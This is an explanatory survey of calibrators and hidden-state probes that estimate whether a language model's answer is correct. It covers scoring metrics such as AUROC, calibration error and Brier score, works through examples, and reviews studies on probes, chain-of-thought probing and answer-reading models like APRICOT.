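# External calibrators and probes that predict whether a language model's answer is correct

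## What a calibrator is and how it is scored

A calibrator is a separate predictor that estimates the chance that a language model's answer is correct. Developers train it on the model's past answers, each marked right or wrong, then apply it to new answers that nobody has checked. They can use the estimate to decide whether to send an answer straight to a user, send it to a human reviewer first, or withhold it. Calibrators range from a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers to a second language model that reads the first one's answers. Researchers also call them correctness models, assessors or uncertainty estimators.

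Calibrators are useful because a wrong answer from a language model often looks just like a right one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In May 2025 they asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of first author Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT gave a title, a university and the year 2002. DeepSeek gave another title and placed it at Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave a third, from MIT in 2007. All three titles and all three years were wrong. A user who saw only one of these replies would have found nothing in it to suggest an error.

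The answering model is the language model whose answers are being judged. It gives some evidence about its own reliability without any extra training. Stated confidence is the probability or confidence word the model writes when asked how sure it is, and anyone who can prompt the model can obtain it. Token probability is the probability the model assigned to the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its reply. The model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token, so the probabilities of the tokens it produced can serve as a rough measure of confidence. Obtaining them requires more access to the model, and many commercial providers do not release them.

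Calibrators come in three kinds, which differ in what they take as input. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that reads hidden states, the vectors of numbers a model holds at one layer and one token while it processes text. Building a probe requires access to these states, either by running the model or through its provider. A question-only predictor reads only the text of the question, so it can run before the model answers. An answer reader is a separate language model that reads the question and the reply and outputs the probability that the reply is correct. It needs only text, which makes it the natural choice for customers of a closed model. Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) built one in *Pinocchio* by fine-tuning an open model with 8 billion parameters, and a version a tenth of that size ranked answers about as well.

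A probe can also make its prediction before the model answers. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on hidden states taken after the model had read the question but before it generated anything. They call these question-only probes. They still count as probes here because their input is the model's internal state, which an outsider could not compute from the question's text.

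Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, studied systems that may decline to answer, and took the idea of a calibrator from work dating back to the 1990s. Their calibrator was a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) with seven inputs: the length of the passage, the length of the predicted answer and the model's five highest output probabilities. On a mix of familiar and unfamiliar questions, the system could answer 56% of them at 80% accuracy with the calibrator, compared with 48% using a cut-off on the model's own top probability. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, fine-tuned language models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small neural network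 on hidden states to separate true statements from false ones. On topics absent from its training, the network was right 71% to 83% of the time, depending on the language model, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Training on graded answers

Builders train all three kinds in much the same way. They collect questions with known answers and pose them to the answering model. Hayes and colleagues used 20 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and gathered 32,419 training responses from seven models.

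The replies then need to be graded. Where answers are short, a program can compare them with the reference. Hayes and colleagues did this for fifteen of their benchmarks and used a language model as judge for the other five, counting refusals and empty replies as wrong. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) let the answering models write at length and gave a judge model every reply along with the correct answer. Any grading mistake becomes a wrong label in the training data, and the choice of grader also affects how well a calibrator works outside its training domain.

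Each graded reply becomes one record containing the question, the answer, a label (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and, if the builders can get it, the hidden state. The builders then split the records into a training set and a test set, and they must keep all answers to the same question in one set. Otherwise, when several models have answered a question or one model has answered it several times, a calibrator can do well on the test by memorizing which questions are hard. Hayes and colleagues split their data this way, and Xiao and colleagues, who trained on the answers of eight models at once, held out the same questions for every model. Xiao and colleagues used about 70% of each set of graded answers for training (close to 10,000 examples) and 25% for testing. In some experiments they used the remaining 5% for recalibration, which means fitting a simple curve so that the scores match observed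 accuracy.

Fitting adjusts the calibrator so that its probabilities match the labels as closely as possible, usually by minimizing a penalty called cross-entropy. If the calibrator gives probability p that an answer is right, the penalty is −ln(p) when the answer is right and −ln(1 − p) when it is wrong. For a wrong answer, a prediction of 0.6 gets a penalty of 0.92 and a prediction of 0.99 gets 4.6, so confident mistakes dominate the training. After fitting, the builders run the calibrator on the test questions and compare its probabilities with the grades.

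A calibrator can be trained and scored well only if the answering model fails fairly often. A calibrator that trains on 97 right answers and 3 wrong ones can keep its penalty low by predicting "right" every time, and it has only three errors to learn from. This is a problem with strong models. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) covers 33 models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, split into six domains. The median combination of model and domain contained 20 errors, and one contained two. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), two GPT-6 models came so close to a perfect score on one set of questions that the study could not estimate how well their probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones.

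A ranking score is just as unreliable when a model gets too few answers right. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tested error detectors on two small models that answered only 12 and 5 of 200 trivia questions correctly. The confidence intervals on the ranking scores were up to 0.36 wide, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With five right answers, moving one from the top of the ranking to the bottom changes the score by 0.2. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), two of 28 combinations of dataset and model had no ranking score because the answers were all right or all wrong.

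Hayes and colleagues dealt with this by favouring benchmarks on which strong models score between 20% and 80%. They excluded MMLU as too easy and FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, as too hard. More than half of their benchmarks involve images, because good models still make mistakes on them. The drawback is that about half of the answers the calibrator learns from are wrong, while a deployed model may be right far more often. Their calibrator ranked answers less well on easier benchmarks, scoring 0.72 on the eight where accuracy was at least 65% and 0.91 on the five in the middle range.

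### Ranking and calibration

The ranking score in those studies is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The name comes from a graph, but the number has a simpler reading. Pick one correct answer and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the chance that the calibrator gives the correct one the higher score, with half credit for a tie:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(p^{+} > p^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p^{+} = p^{-})$$

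Here p⁺ is the score of the correct answer and p⁻ is the score of the wrong one. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every probability does not change it.

Calibration error (ECE, for "expected calibration error") measures whether the probabilities mean what they appear to mean. Of all the answers that receive a score near 0.8, about 80% should be correct. To check this, one sorts the N predictions into bands of similar confidence and takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each band. The average of those gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each band, is the ECE:

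$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\bigr|$$

The choice of bands is a convention that varies between papers. Hayes and colleagues use 15 bands of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use 10 with equal numbers of predictions, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome y, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

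$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and a predictor that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.25. Good ranking and good calibration both lower the score, so it is a convenient single measure, but a change in it could come from either.

A predictor can be perfectly calibrated and still give no indication of which answers to trust. Suppose the answering model gets six of ten answers right, and a predictor gives all ten a probability of 0.6. Every prediction falls in one band, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so the calibration error is zero. There are 6 × 4 = 24 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. All 24 pairs are ties, and each tie earns half a point, so AUROC is 12/24 = 0.5. The predictor's Brier score is (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²)/10 = 0.24.

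A second predictor gives 0.95 to each of the six right answers and 0.85 to each of the four wrong ones. It scores the right answer higher in all 24 pairs, so its AUROC is 1. With ten bands of equal width, its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37, which is very poor, and its Brier score of 0.29 is worse than that of the first predictor, which cannot rank answers. The second predictor is still more useful, because a cut-off at 0.9 separates right from wrong without a mistake, and a few labelled answers would be enough to correct its probabilities. No such correction can help the first predictor separate them, because any curve maps equal scores to equal scores. Kamath and colleagues make the general point that a system that answers above some threshold and abstains below it depends on relative confidence, whereas calibration error depends on the absolute numbers.

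Real results also show that a good AUROC can accompany a poor calibration error, and the reverse. In the rheumatology study, Microsoft-Decision-1 had an AUROC of 0.811 but a calibration error of 0.331. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes and colleagues recalibrated the answering models' stated confidence, which lowered its calibration error to 0.009, compared with 0.107 for their own calibrator. Choosing by calibration error alone would therefore have favored the recalibrated confidence, even though its AUROC was 0.644 and the calibrator's was 0.863.

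Brier scores also depend on how often the answering model is right. A predictor that always outputs the model's overall accuracy scores 0.24 when that accuracy is 60% and about 0.05 when it is 95%, though in neither case can it tell right answers from wrong ones. Kadavath and colleagues warn that on a set of mathematics problems their model mostly failed, the Brier score mainly reflects the many wrong answers that received low predictions. Brier scores are safe to compare when they come from the same set of answers, but much less so when they come from different sets.

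### How pooled scores flatter

AUROC also has a weakness when a test mixes easy and hard questions. For example, a test might have two domains with 100 questions each, where the answering model gets 90% right in the first and 30% right in the second. A predictor that uses only a question's domain outputs 0.9 for every question in the first and 0.3 for every question in the second.

Across both domains there are 120 right answers and 80 wrong ones, which make 9,600 pairs. In 90 × 70 = 6,300 pairs, the right answer comes from the easy domain and the wrong one from the hard domain, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In 30 × 10 = 300 pairs, the right answer comes from the hard domain and the wrong one from the easy domain, so it ranks them incorrectly. The remaining 3,000 pairs each lie within a single domain, where both answers have the same score. Each of these ties counts as half a point,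 which adds 1,500 points. The pooled AUROC is therefore 7,800/9,600, or about 0.81. Calibration error is zero and the Brier score is a respectable 0.15, but the AUROC within either domain is only 0.5.

The figure of 0.81 is correct, and it would be useful if real traffic had the same mixture of questions. An operator could then release the answers scored 0.9 and send the rest to a reviewer, which would raise the accuracy of the unreviewed answers from 60% to 90%. But if a hospital's staff ask only medical questions, all their questions fall in one domain, and the predictor would give every answer the same score.

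Adding more domains makes the problem worse. In a pool of twenty domains of equal size, at most one pair in twenty compares two answers from the same domain, so the pooled score depends almost entirely on comparisons between domains. The test set in *Pinocchio* comes from twenty benchmarks of roughly similar size, on which accuracy runs from 17% to 88%. With the sizes and accuracies that Hayes and colleagues list, a lookup table containing only the accuracy on each benchmark would reach a pooled AUROC of about 0.75, though this estimate is slightly generous because the table would use accuracies from the test itself. The answering models' raw stated confidence reached 0.61 on the same answers. The paper's calibrator also receives the benchmark's name as input, so it could in principle learn such a table.

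It has clearly learned more than that, since its AUROC averaged over the separate benchmarks is 0.793, well above the 0.5 that a lookup table would get. The average is below the pooled AUROC of 0.863, as we would expect from the two-domain example, but Hayes and colleagues do not say what causes the drop. The individual figures range from 0.557 to 0.958 and are noisy because each benchmark contributes only 58 to 125 answers.

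The same effect can arise between single questions. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, imagine two questions with ten responses each. Nine responses to the first question are correct, and all ten get a score of 1. One response to the second is correct, and all ten get a score of 0. The pooled AUROC is 0.9, but the AUROC within each question is 0.5. They also tested several scores based on token probability in five models on mathematics and science questions. In every model, every score was better at identifying which questions the model tended to get right than at distinguishing right from wrong responses to the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, within-question performance was close to chance.

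Comparing answers to the same question is therefore a much stricter test, because a predictor cannot score well just by judging how hard the question is. Hayes and colleagues ran this test on 397 questions that some of their models had answered correctly and others had not. A predictor that sees only the question must score 0.5 on this test, since its input is the same for every answer. Their predictor that reads the answer scored 0.726.

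## Probes that read the model's hidden states

A language model turns each input token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector, partly with information from earlier tokens, to produce a hidden state. In Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 36 layers, each hidden state is a list of 2,560 numbers, and a 500-token prompt produces 18,000 hidden states. A probe typically takes one of them, multiplies each number by a weight, and adds up the results to get a score. Training changes the probe's weights but not the language model's.

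### From a hidden state to a score

The simplest recipe is the difference-of-means probe, which Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used. They recorded the hidden state at the same layer and token position for thousands of graded questions and took two averages: μ_true over the questions the model answered correctly, and μ_false over the rest. The probe's direction w runs from the second average to the first, and the score measures how far along that direction a new hidden state h lies:

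$$w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \frac{(h - \mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

Here μ is the midpoint between the two averages, so a positive score means h is on the side of the right answers. The score ranks answers, but it can be any number, so it is not a probability.

A logistic-regression probe also computes a weighted sum. It searches for the weights that minimize the cross-entropy penalty on the training answers, and it squeezes the sum into a probability:

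$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a\cdot h + b)}}$$

The vector a holds the weights and b is a constant offset. A probe with thousands of weights, trained on only a few hundred answers, could match every training label by coincidence. Builders therefore add a penalty on large weights, and some first compress the hidden state into fewer numbers.

An example with hidden states of two numbers shows how the two probes can differ. Suppose the hidden states for two right answers are (0, 3) and (8, 3), and those for two wrong answers are (−4, −1) and (6, −1). The averages are (4, 3) and (1, −1), so w = (3, 4), its length is 5 and the midpoint μ is (2.5, 1). For the wrong answer at (6, −1), h − μ is (3.5, −2) and the score is (3 × 3.5 − 4 × 2)/5 = 0.5.

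| Hidden state | Answer | Difference-of-means score | Logistic probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 3) | right | 0.1 | 0.88 |
| (8, 3) | right | 4.9 | 0.88 |
| (−4, −1) | wrong | −5.5 | 0.12 |
| (6, −1) | wrong | 0.5 | 0.12 |

The difference-of-means probe ranks the wrong answer at (6, −1) above the right answer at (0, 3) because it gives weight to the first number. That number's average differs between the two groups, but it also varies widely within each. Logistic regression takes the spread into account and puts almost all the weight on the second number, which separates the groups on its own. The last column of the table uses a = (0, 1) and b = −1.

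This weakness seems to matter little in real hidden states. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. After the researchers reduced the hidden states to between two and eight dimensions, a rule that compared the distances to the two averages came within 0.02 AUROC of a trained linear probe. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) used 50 training questions and found that logistic regression and the difference of means differed by at most 2.1 percentage points in their accuracy at picking answers. The researchers in both studies supplied the right and wrong answers, so the results concern recognizing a correct answer in the prompt, which may be easier than predicting the model's own mistakes.

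Non-linear probes have not shown a consistent advantage either. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) compared linear probes with small neural networks on mathematics and coding questions. For GPT-OSS-20B at its highest reasoning setting, the neural network had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.64 for the linear probe. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on coding problems, the neural network did far worse, with 0.56 compared with the linear probe's 0.91. A linear probe is the sensible default because it is less prone to overfitting.

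### Choosing the layer, the token and the number of labels

Probes usually work best on layers at or somewhat past the middle of the model. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested every second layer in their smaller models and every fourth in the larger ones. They found that early layers gave poor predictions and that performance levelled off around the midpoint. In Cho and colleagues' eight models with at least a billion parameters, the best layer was between 46% and 75% of the way through the model. Armstrong and colleagues found it between 56% and 70% in five models. The three old GPT-2 models that Cho and colleagues tested were exceptions, with the best results at or next to the final layer.

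Probes usually read the hidden state of the last token before the prediction is due. A token's hidden state can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones, so the last token of the question is the first whose hidden state can reflect the whole question. Chat models add a few fixed marker tokens after the user's text, and Lugoloobi and colleagues let their training procedure pick among those. A probe can instead use the average of the hidden states over many tokens, which helps if the useful information is spread across them.

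Probes need few labels. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got robust results on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, from 160 graded answers, and 2,560 were enough to match the performance from all 48,540. AUROC on TriviaQA ranged from 0.73 to 0.83 across six models. The direction learned on TriviaQA also predicted correctness on other factual subjects, but not on grade-school mathematics.

Armstrong and colleagues needed only 50 training questions, and doubling the number brought no improvement. Each question came with a right answer and several wrong ones, and subtracting the hidden states for one from those for the other cancels whatever they have in common, such as the topic. A deployer would rarely have this advantage, because a model's real answers normally come one per question, and the right answers may differ from the wrong ones in topic, length and difficulty as well as correctness.

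### Predicting before the answer

Kadavath and colleagues trained an early predictor in 2022 and called its output P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question from the model and graded them by matching text. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training set. Cross-entropy on those copies is lowest at a prediction of 20/30, so the predictor learned a success rate instead of a yes or no. They attached a small extra output to the model and read the prediction from it at the last token of the question, before the model generated an answer.

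The 52-billion-parameter version reached an AUROC of 0.864 on held-out trivia questions, where a question counted as known if more than half of the sampled answers were right. P(IK) also depended on the rest of the prompt. It was 18% for a question about which state set up a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, and rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question.

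P(IK) estimates whether a model will answer correctly, not whether it knows the answer, so the name is slightly misleading. For example, a model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 can pick at random and be right about three times in four. Kadavath and colleagues also fine-tuned the whole model along with the extra output, so their result shows what a model can learn to predict about its own answers. A modern probe leaves the model unchanged and tests what its hidden states already contain.

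*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) tested a probe on 444 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that checks programs by running them. Qwen3-4B solved 40% of the problems on the first attempt. Di Cicco compressed the hidden state at the last token of each prompt and fitted a logistic regression to predict from it whether the program would pass. The average AUROC was 0.881 over 50 random training and test splits.

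Picking the layer with the best test score would have inflated that figure, because among many layers, one will score well by luck. Di Cicco therefore chose the layer using only the training problems in each split. Layer 30 of 36 was chosen most often, but this provides little evidence about the middle of the model, since the study recorded only layers 29 to 36.

Long prompts often describe hard problems, so a probe might do well just by detecting prompt length. Token count alone gave an AUROC of 0.657. Di Cicco used linear regression to predict each of the hidden state's 2,560 numbers from prompt length, subtracted the predictions and trained the probe on what remained. AUROC fell only to 0.842, so most of the signal is something other than length.

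The probe could still be detecting something that is available from the problem's text alone. Lugoloobi and colleagues also used LiveCodeBench, with other models, and compared their probes with a classifier that received only word frequencies from the prompt. For two Qwen2.5-Coder models, the word-frequency classifier scored 0.86 and 0.84, and the probes scored 0.91 and 0.90. For a distilled version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the classifier scored slightly higher than the probe, 0.83 against 0.81. Di Cicco's study has no such comparison, so its score of 0.842 does not show how much the hidden state adds to the wording of the prompt.

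Predictions from the question alone also get worse when the model reasons for longer. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics problems at three levels of reasoning effort and took a majority vote over five answers. Accuracy rose from 86.6% at the lowest level to 92.0% at the highest, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. The fall may be partly because longer reasoning leaves more of the outcome undecided when the question ends. The model also made fewer mistakes for a probe to learn from.

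### Reading the answer as it begins

Waiting for the first token of the answer adds little compute. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, trained classifiers on the hidden state at that token in six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. They used random forests, which can pick up non-linear patterns, and reported that these predicted correctness with about 75% accuracy on TriviaQA and MMLU.

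Gemma 2 9B answered about 73.5% of the TriviaQA test questions correctly, so a classifier that always predicted "right" would have had the same accuracy. The probe's accuracy was 78.5%, and its AUROC was only 0.616. Qwen 2.5 7B was right closer to half the time, which leaves more room for a probe to help. Its probe was 78.2% accurate, compared with 56.7% for a constant guess, and had an AUROC of 0.774. Across all six models, AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.77 on TriviaQA and from 0.58 to 0.74 on MMLU.

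Liu and colleagues got better results on TriviaQA when they converted hidden states into predictions about the next token. This technique, the logit lens, applies the model's own output step to an intermediate layer, as if the computation had stopped there. They measured how spread out the resulting probabilities were and how highly the token that the model finally produced ranked at each layer. Classifiers trained on these measurements reached AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85. These classifiers used every layer, whereas the hidden-state classifier used only the best single layer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the conversion.

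### Probing a chain of thought

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, often trying several routes. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict whether the provisional answers in this working were correct. They split each chain of thought where the model changed course, detected from words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and had another language model extract and grade the provisional answer in each piece. The probe took as input the final-layer hidden state at the last token of the piece. The search over probe designs allowed small neural networks, but in many cases it chose a linear probe.

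For an 8-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, the probe's AUROC was 0.82 on grade-school mathematics, 0.84 on harder competition problems and 0.67 on logic puzzles. Calibration error was mostly low, ranging from 0.01 to 0.14 across six models and four datasets. The probe could also predict correctness before the provisional answer appeared. On the competition problems, its accuracy was 14 points lower a tenth of the way through a piece than at the end, where it peaked at 79%. Most of the improvement came at the very beginning and end.

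The location of the chosen token matters more in a long chain of thought than in a short question. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tested whether probes could predict, from arbitrary points in the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, which option the model would finally choose. Linear probes on a single token performed near chance, while attention probes, which combine the tokens' hidden states using learned weights, succeeded. These probes did not predict whether the chosen option was correct, but token position probably matters for that task too. Zhang and colleagues probed tokens at the ends of paragraphs and got their best results where the model had just reached an answer.

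Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, instead averaged the hidden states over only the first 48 tokens of reasoning. The model was Ouro-RLTT, which has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its layers four times for every token. On synthetic logic questions, restricted to answers that had not yet stated a conclusion, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probability.

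Kirin then tested whether simpler signals could explain the result. On 1,164 new questions, a baseline that combined token probability with simple facts about each question, such as the number of steps in its proof, scored 0.681, and the hidden states scored 0.683. Combining the two raised the score to 0.734, but the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Question difficulty could account for much of the original success, but apparently not all of it. In 73 pairs of one right and one wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time. A word-frequency classifier given the same 48 tokens did just as well, at 75%, and both mostly detected answers that would reach a wrong conclusion early. The same comparison on grade-school mathematics gave no clear result.

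The mathematics test also showed that a token limit can make correctness labels misleading. When Kirin allowed the model 224 tokens per answer, 60.6% of its answers counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that a program could read were correct. Many of the answers marked wrong under the shorter limit had been cut off before they were finished, and a probe trained on those labels would have learned to predict long solutions.

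Classifiers that use only the written reasoning remain hard for probes to beat with larger models and harder problems. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, trained a probe on the reasoning of Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. It combined the hidden states from every step of a solution and reached an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier given eleven features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model backtracked, scored 0.78 and 0.77. The probe's lead was smaller than the 0.05 the researchers had decided in advance to require as evidence that it used information in the hidden states. Adding the probe's score as a twelfth feature did improve the text classifier, so the two signals only partly overlap.

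### Detecting a flaw and predicting an error

A probe learns whatever separates its two training groups. Armstrong and colleagues computed one direction from the difference between a question with its correct answer and the same question with no answer. The direction was very consistent across questions, but it was nearly useless for finding the right answer because it had captured the presence of an answer. With Gemma-2-2B, it picked the right option on 27.6% of multiple-choice science questions. A direction from wrong answers to right ones, computed at the same layer, picked the right option 66.5% of the time.

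The same problem is harder to notice when the training groups seem relevant to correctness. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) tested whether a probe that detects mistakes in a model's working also predicts wrong answers. They wrote 500 arithmetic problems that take two to four steps. For each problem, they made a clean version of the earlier working and a corrupted version with a wrong intermediate result, such as one ten times too large. For each of four models, one of which they also ran in a thinking mode, they trained a logistic-regression probe on the hidden states to tell the two versions apart.

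The probe detected mistakes almost perfectly, with AUROCs from 0.985 to 0.997. Keeping all versions of a problem in the same part of the data changed the AUROC by at most 0.003. When the researchers left one type of mistake out of training, the probe still detected that type with an AUROC above 0.91.

They then tested whether, among the corrupted problems, the probe gave higher scores to those where the corruption had made the final answer wrong. Its AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, no better than guessing. Detection was also only loosely connected to accuracy in Qwen3-4B. Turning on thinking mode reduced the model's accuracy on corrupted problems from 27.9% to 1.2% but barely changed the detection score.

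Even a perfect detector of corrupted problems can be a poor calibrator. The models solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems, and corruption lowered their accuracy by 4 to 8 percentage points. Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 clean problems and 24 of 100 corrupted ones, and a detector gives all the clean problems one score and all the corrupted problems a lower one. The 54 right answers and 146 wrong ones form 7,884 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The detector ranks 30 × 76 = 2,280 pairs correctly and ties on 3,924. Counting each tie as half, its AUROC for predicting correctness is (2,280 + 1,962)/7,884, or about 0.54. The AUROC is this low because most of the wrong answers had nothing to do with the flaw, and the model solved some of the flawed problems anyway. If corruption had made every answer wrong and the model had otherwise been reliable, the same detector would have been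 an excellent calibrator.

Goel and colleagues trained the probe to detect corruption and then scored it on failure, so they did not show that a probe trained on failures would also perform at chance. They also used an unusual definition of failure, counting a case only if the model was wrong with the corrupted working and right with the clean version. This excludes wrong answers to problems that the model could not solve either way. Still, the result shows that a developer cannot train a probe to find errors planted in prompts and assume that its score will track the chance of a wrong answer.

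A probe that predicts wrong answers does not necessarily identify where the reasoning failed. Subhnil and colleagues had the model continue its reasoning many times from intermediate points in each failed solution. In some solutions, the model had a reasonable chance of success until one step, after which its continuations almost never reached the right answer. In others, which they called near misses, a fresh continuation could still succeed right up to the end. Although their probe for the 8-billion-parameter model had an overall AUROC of 0.81, at a cut-off of 0.5 it wrongly classified 81% of the first group as correct, compared with 47% of the near misses.

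They also trained probes to find the fatal step. In ten runs with the smaller model, the main design never outperformed a rule that picked a step at a fixed fraction of the way through the solution, without using the hidden states. Averaging five of these probes did beat the rule under one of two training schemes, so the hidden states may contain some information about the fatal step's location. The labels may also be too noisy to show it, since the researchers had located each fatal step from no more than 16 continuations at a time.

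## Separate models that read the question and the answer

A deployer without access to a model's hidden states can still train a calibrator on text. The simplest calibrators use only the question, while others also use the model's answer, which requires more compute.

### Predicting from the question alone

A question-only predictor usually starts with a text embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers produced by a separate model trained to place similar texts close together. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) points out that no single number in the list has to represent difficulty or a particular skill. A classifier has to learn from graded answers which combinations of numbers are associated with failure. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues built predictors like this as baselines for their probes. They used an OpenAI model to turn each question into 3,072 numbers, then trained a logistic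 regression and a set of decision trees for each answering model.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) compared a random forest on averaged word vectors, a fine-tuned language model that read the raw question, and a predictor that used ratings of what each task demands. The word-vector predictor took about 40 times as long to run as the one that used ratings.

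Predictors built on embeddings have often performed poorly. In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) combined 41 language models, four types of embedding and three classifiers into 492 model-predictor pairs. They trained and tested the predictors on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Most predictors ranked questions little better than chance, and only a few came near an AUROC of 0.7. No type of embedding was consistently best. Small language models fine-tuned for the same task were not competitive.

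Pacchiardi and colleagues still see two advantages in predicting from the question alone. An operator can avoid running the model on a question it will probably fail. The model's answer also cannot influence the predictor, which matters because training on human feedback can make wrong answers more persuasive.

Another approach is to check how the model did on similar questions. In *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) set aside some graded questions as a reference set. For each new question, they found the most similar ones in that set and recorded how similar each was and whether the model had answered it correctly. A small classifier combined this information with an existing confidence score, such as the model's stated confidence. One of its inputs was the fraction of the nearest questions the model got right, which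 would be 0.8 for four out of five. The classifier consistently outperformed the existing score alone.

Mbacke and colleagues also tried giving the classifier the full embedding, but saw no consistent improvement. They suspect that using so many inputs requires more training data and a more complex classifier. The same problem may have limited the predictors in *PredictaBoard*.

Simple text classifiers can sometimes predict whether an answer is correct as well as the model itself can. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) asked a model the same question about its confidence 20 times and used the share of "yes" replies as its confidence score. Classifiers that used surface features of the question and the model's written output matched or beat that score on three of six benchmarks.

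### APRICOT and the accuracy of similar questions

*Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only* (2024) introduced APRICOT, an early model that reads a question and its answer to predict whether the answer is correct. Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTaV3, a small language model suited to classifying text, on questions paired with answers from Vicuna 7B and GPT-3.5. The questions came from TriviaQA and from CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, with about 12,000 training examples from each.

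APRICOT's training labels are unusual. Ulmer and colleagues first used embeddings to sort the questions into clusters of at least three on similar topics. They then labelled each answer with the answering model's accuracy over the whole cluster. If C(i) is the cluster that contains question i, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the label is:

$$t_i = \frac{1}{|C(i)|}\sum_{j \in C(i)} y_j$$

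One TriviaQA cluster contained three questions about the number of fluid ounces in an imperial pint, half a pint and a quarter of a pint. If the model got two of them right, all three answers, including the wrong one, would have the label 0.67. Training minimized the squared difference between the calibrator's output and this label.

An answer reader can still learn something about individual answers from labels shared by a cluster, because most clusters were small. In a cluster of three, changing one answer from wrong to right raises the label by a third.

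APRICOT separated correct from incorrect answers better than the answering models' own confidence signals did. On CoQA, its AUROC was 0.82 for Vicuna and 0.81 for GPT-3.5, compared with about 0.70 for token probability and 0.54 for confidence stated as a percentage. Its lead over token probability was smaller on TriviaQA, where it scored 0.83 compared with 0.79 for Vicuna, and 0.72 compared with 0.69 for GPT-3.5.

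Much of this performance came from the question. Without the answer, APRICOT's AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.74 in all four combinations of model and dataset. Adding the answer raised it by 0.09 to 0.12 in three of them, but only from 0.71 to 0.72 for GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA.

The cluster labels mainly improved calibration. A version trained on right-or-wrong labels had calibration errors of 0.13 to 0.16, compared with 0.02 to 0.09 for the cluster version. The right-or-wrong version's AUROC was the same or slightly lower in three of the four cases. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the researchers trained the right-or-wrong version with the two classes weighted to have equal influence, which pulls the probabilities away from the model's actual accuracy.

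Later results for APRICOT were weaker, with an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.69 in *Influences on LLM Calibration* (2025). In one set of comparisons, the answering model's own probabilities ranked answers better than APRICOT did under two of four prompt styles, although their calibration error was about four times as high.

### One calibrator for eight models

APRICOT needs a new calibrator for each answering model. Xiao and colleagues instead trained one calibrator, the Generalized Correctness Model, on the pooled answers of eight Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They built it by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

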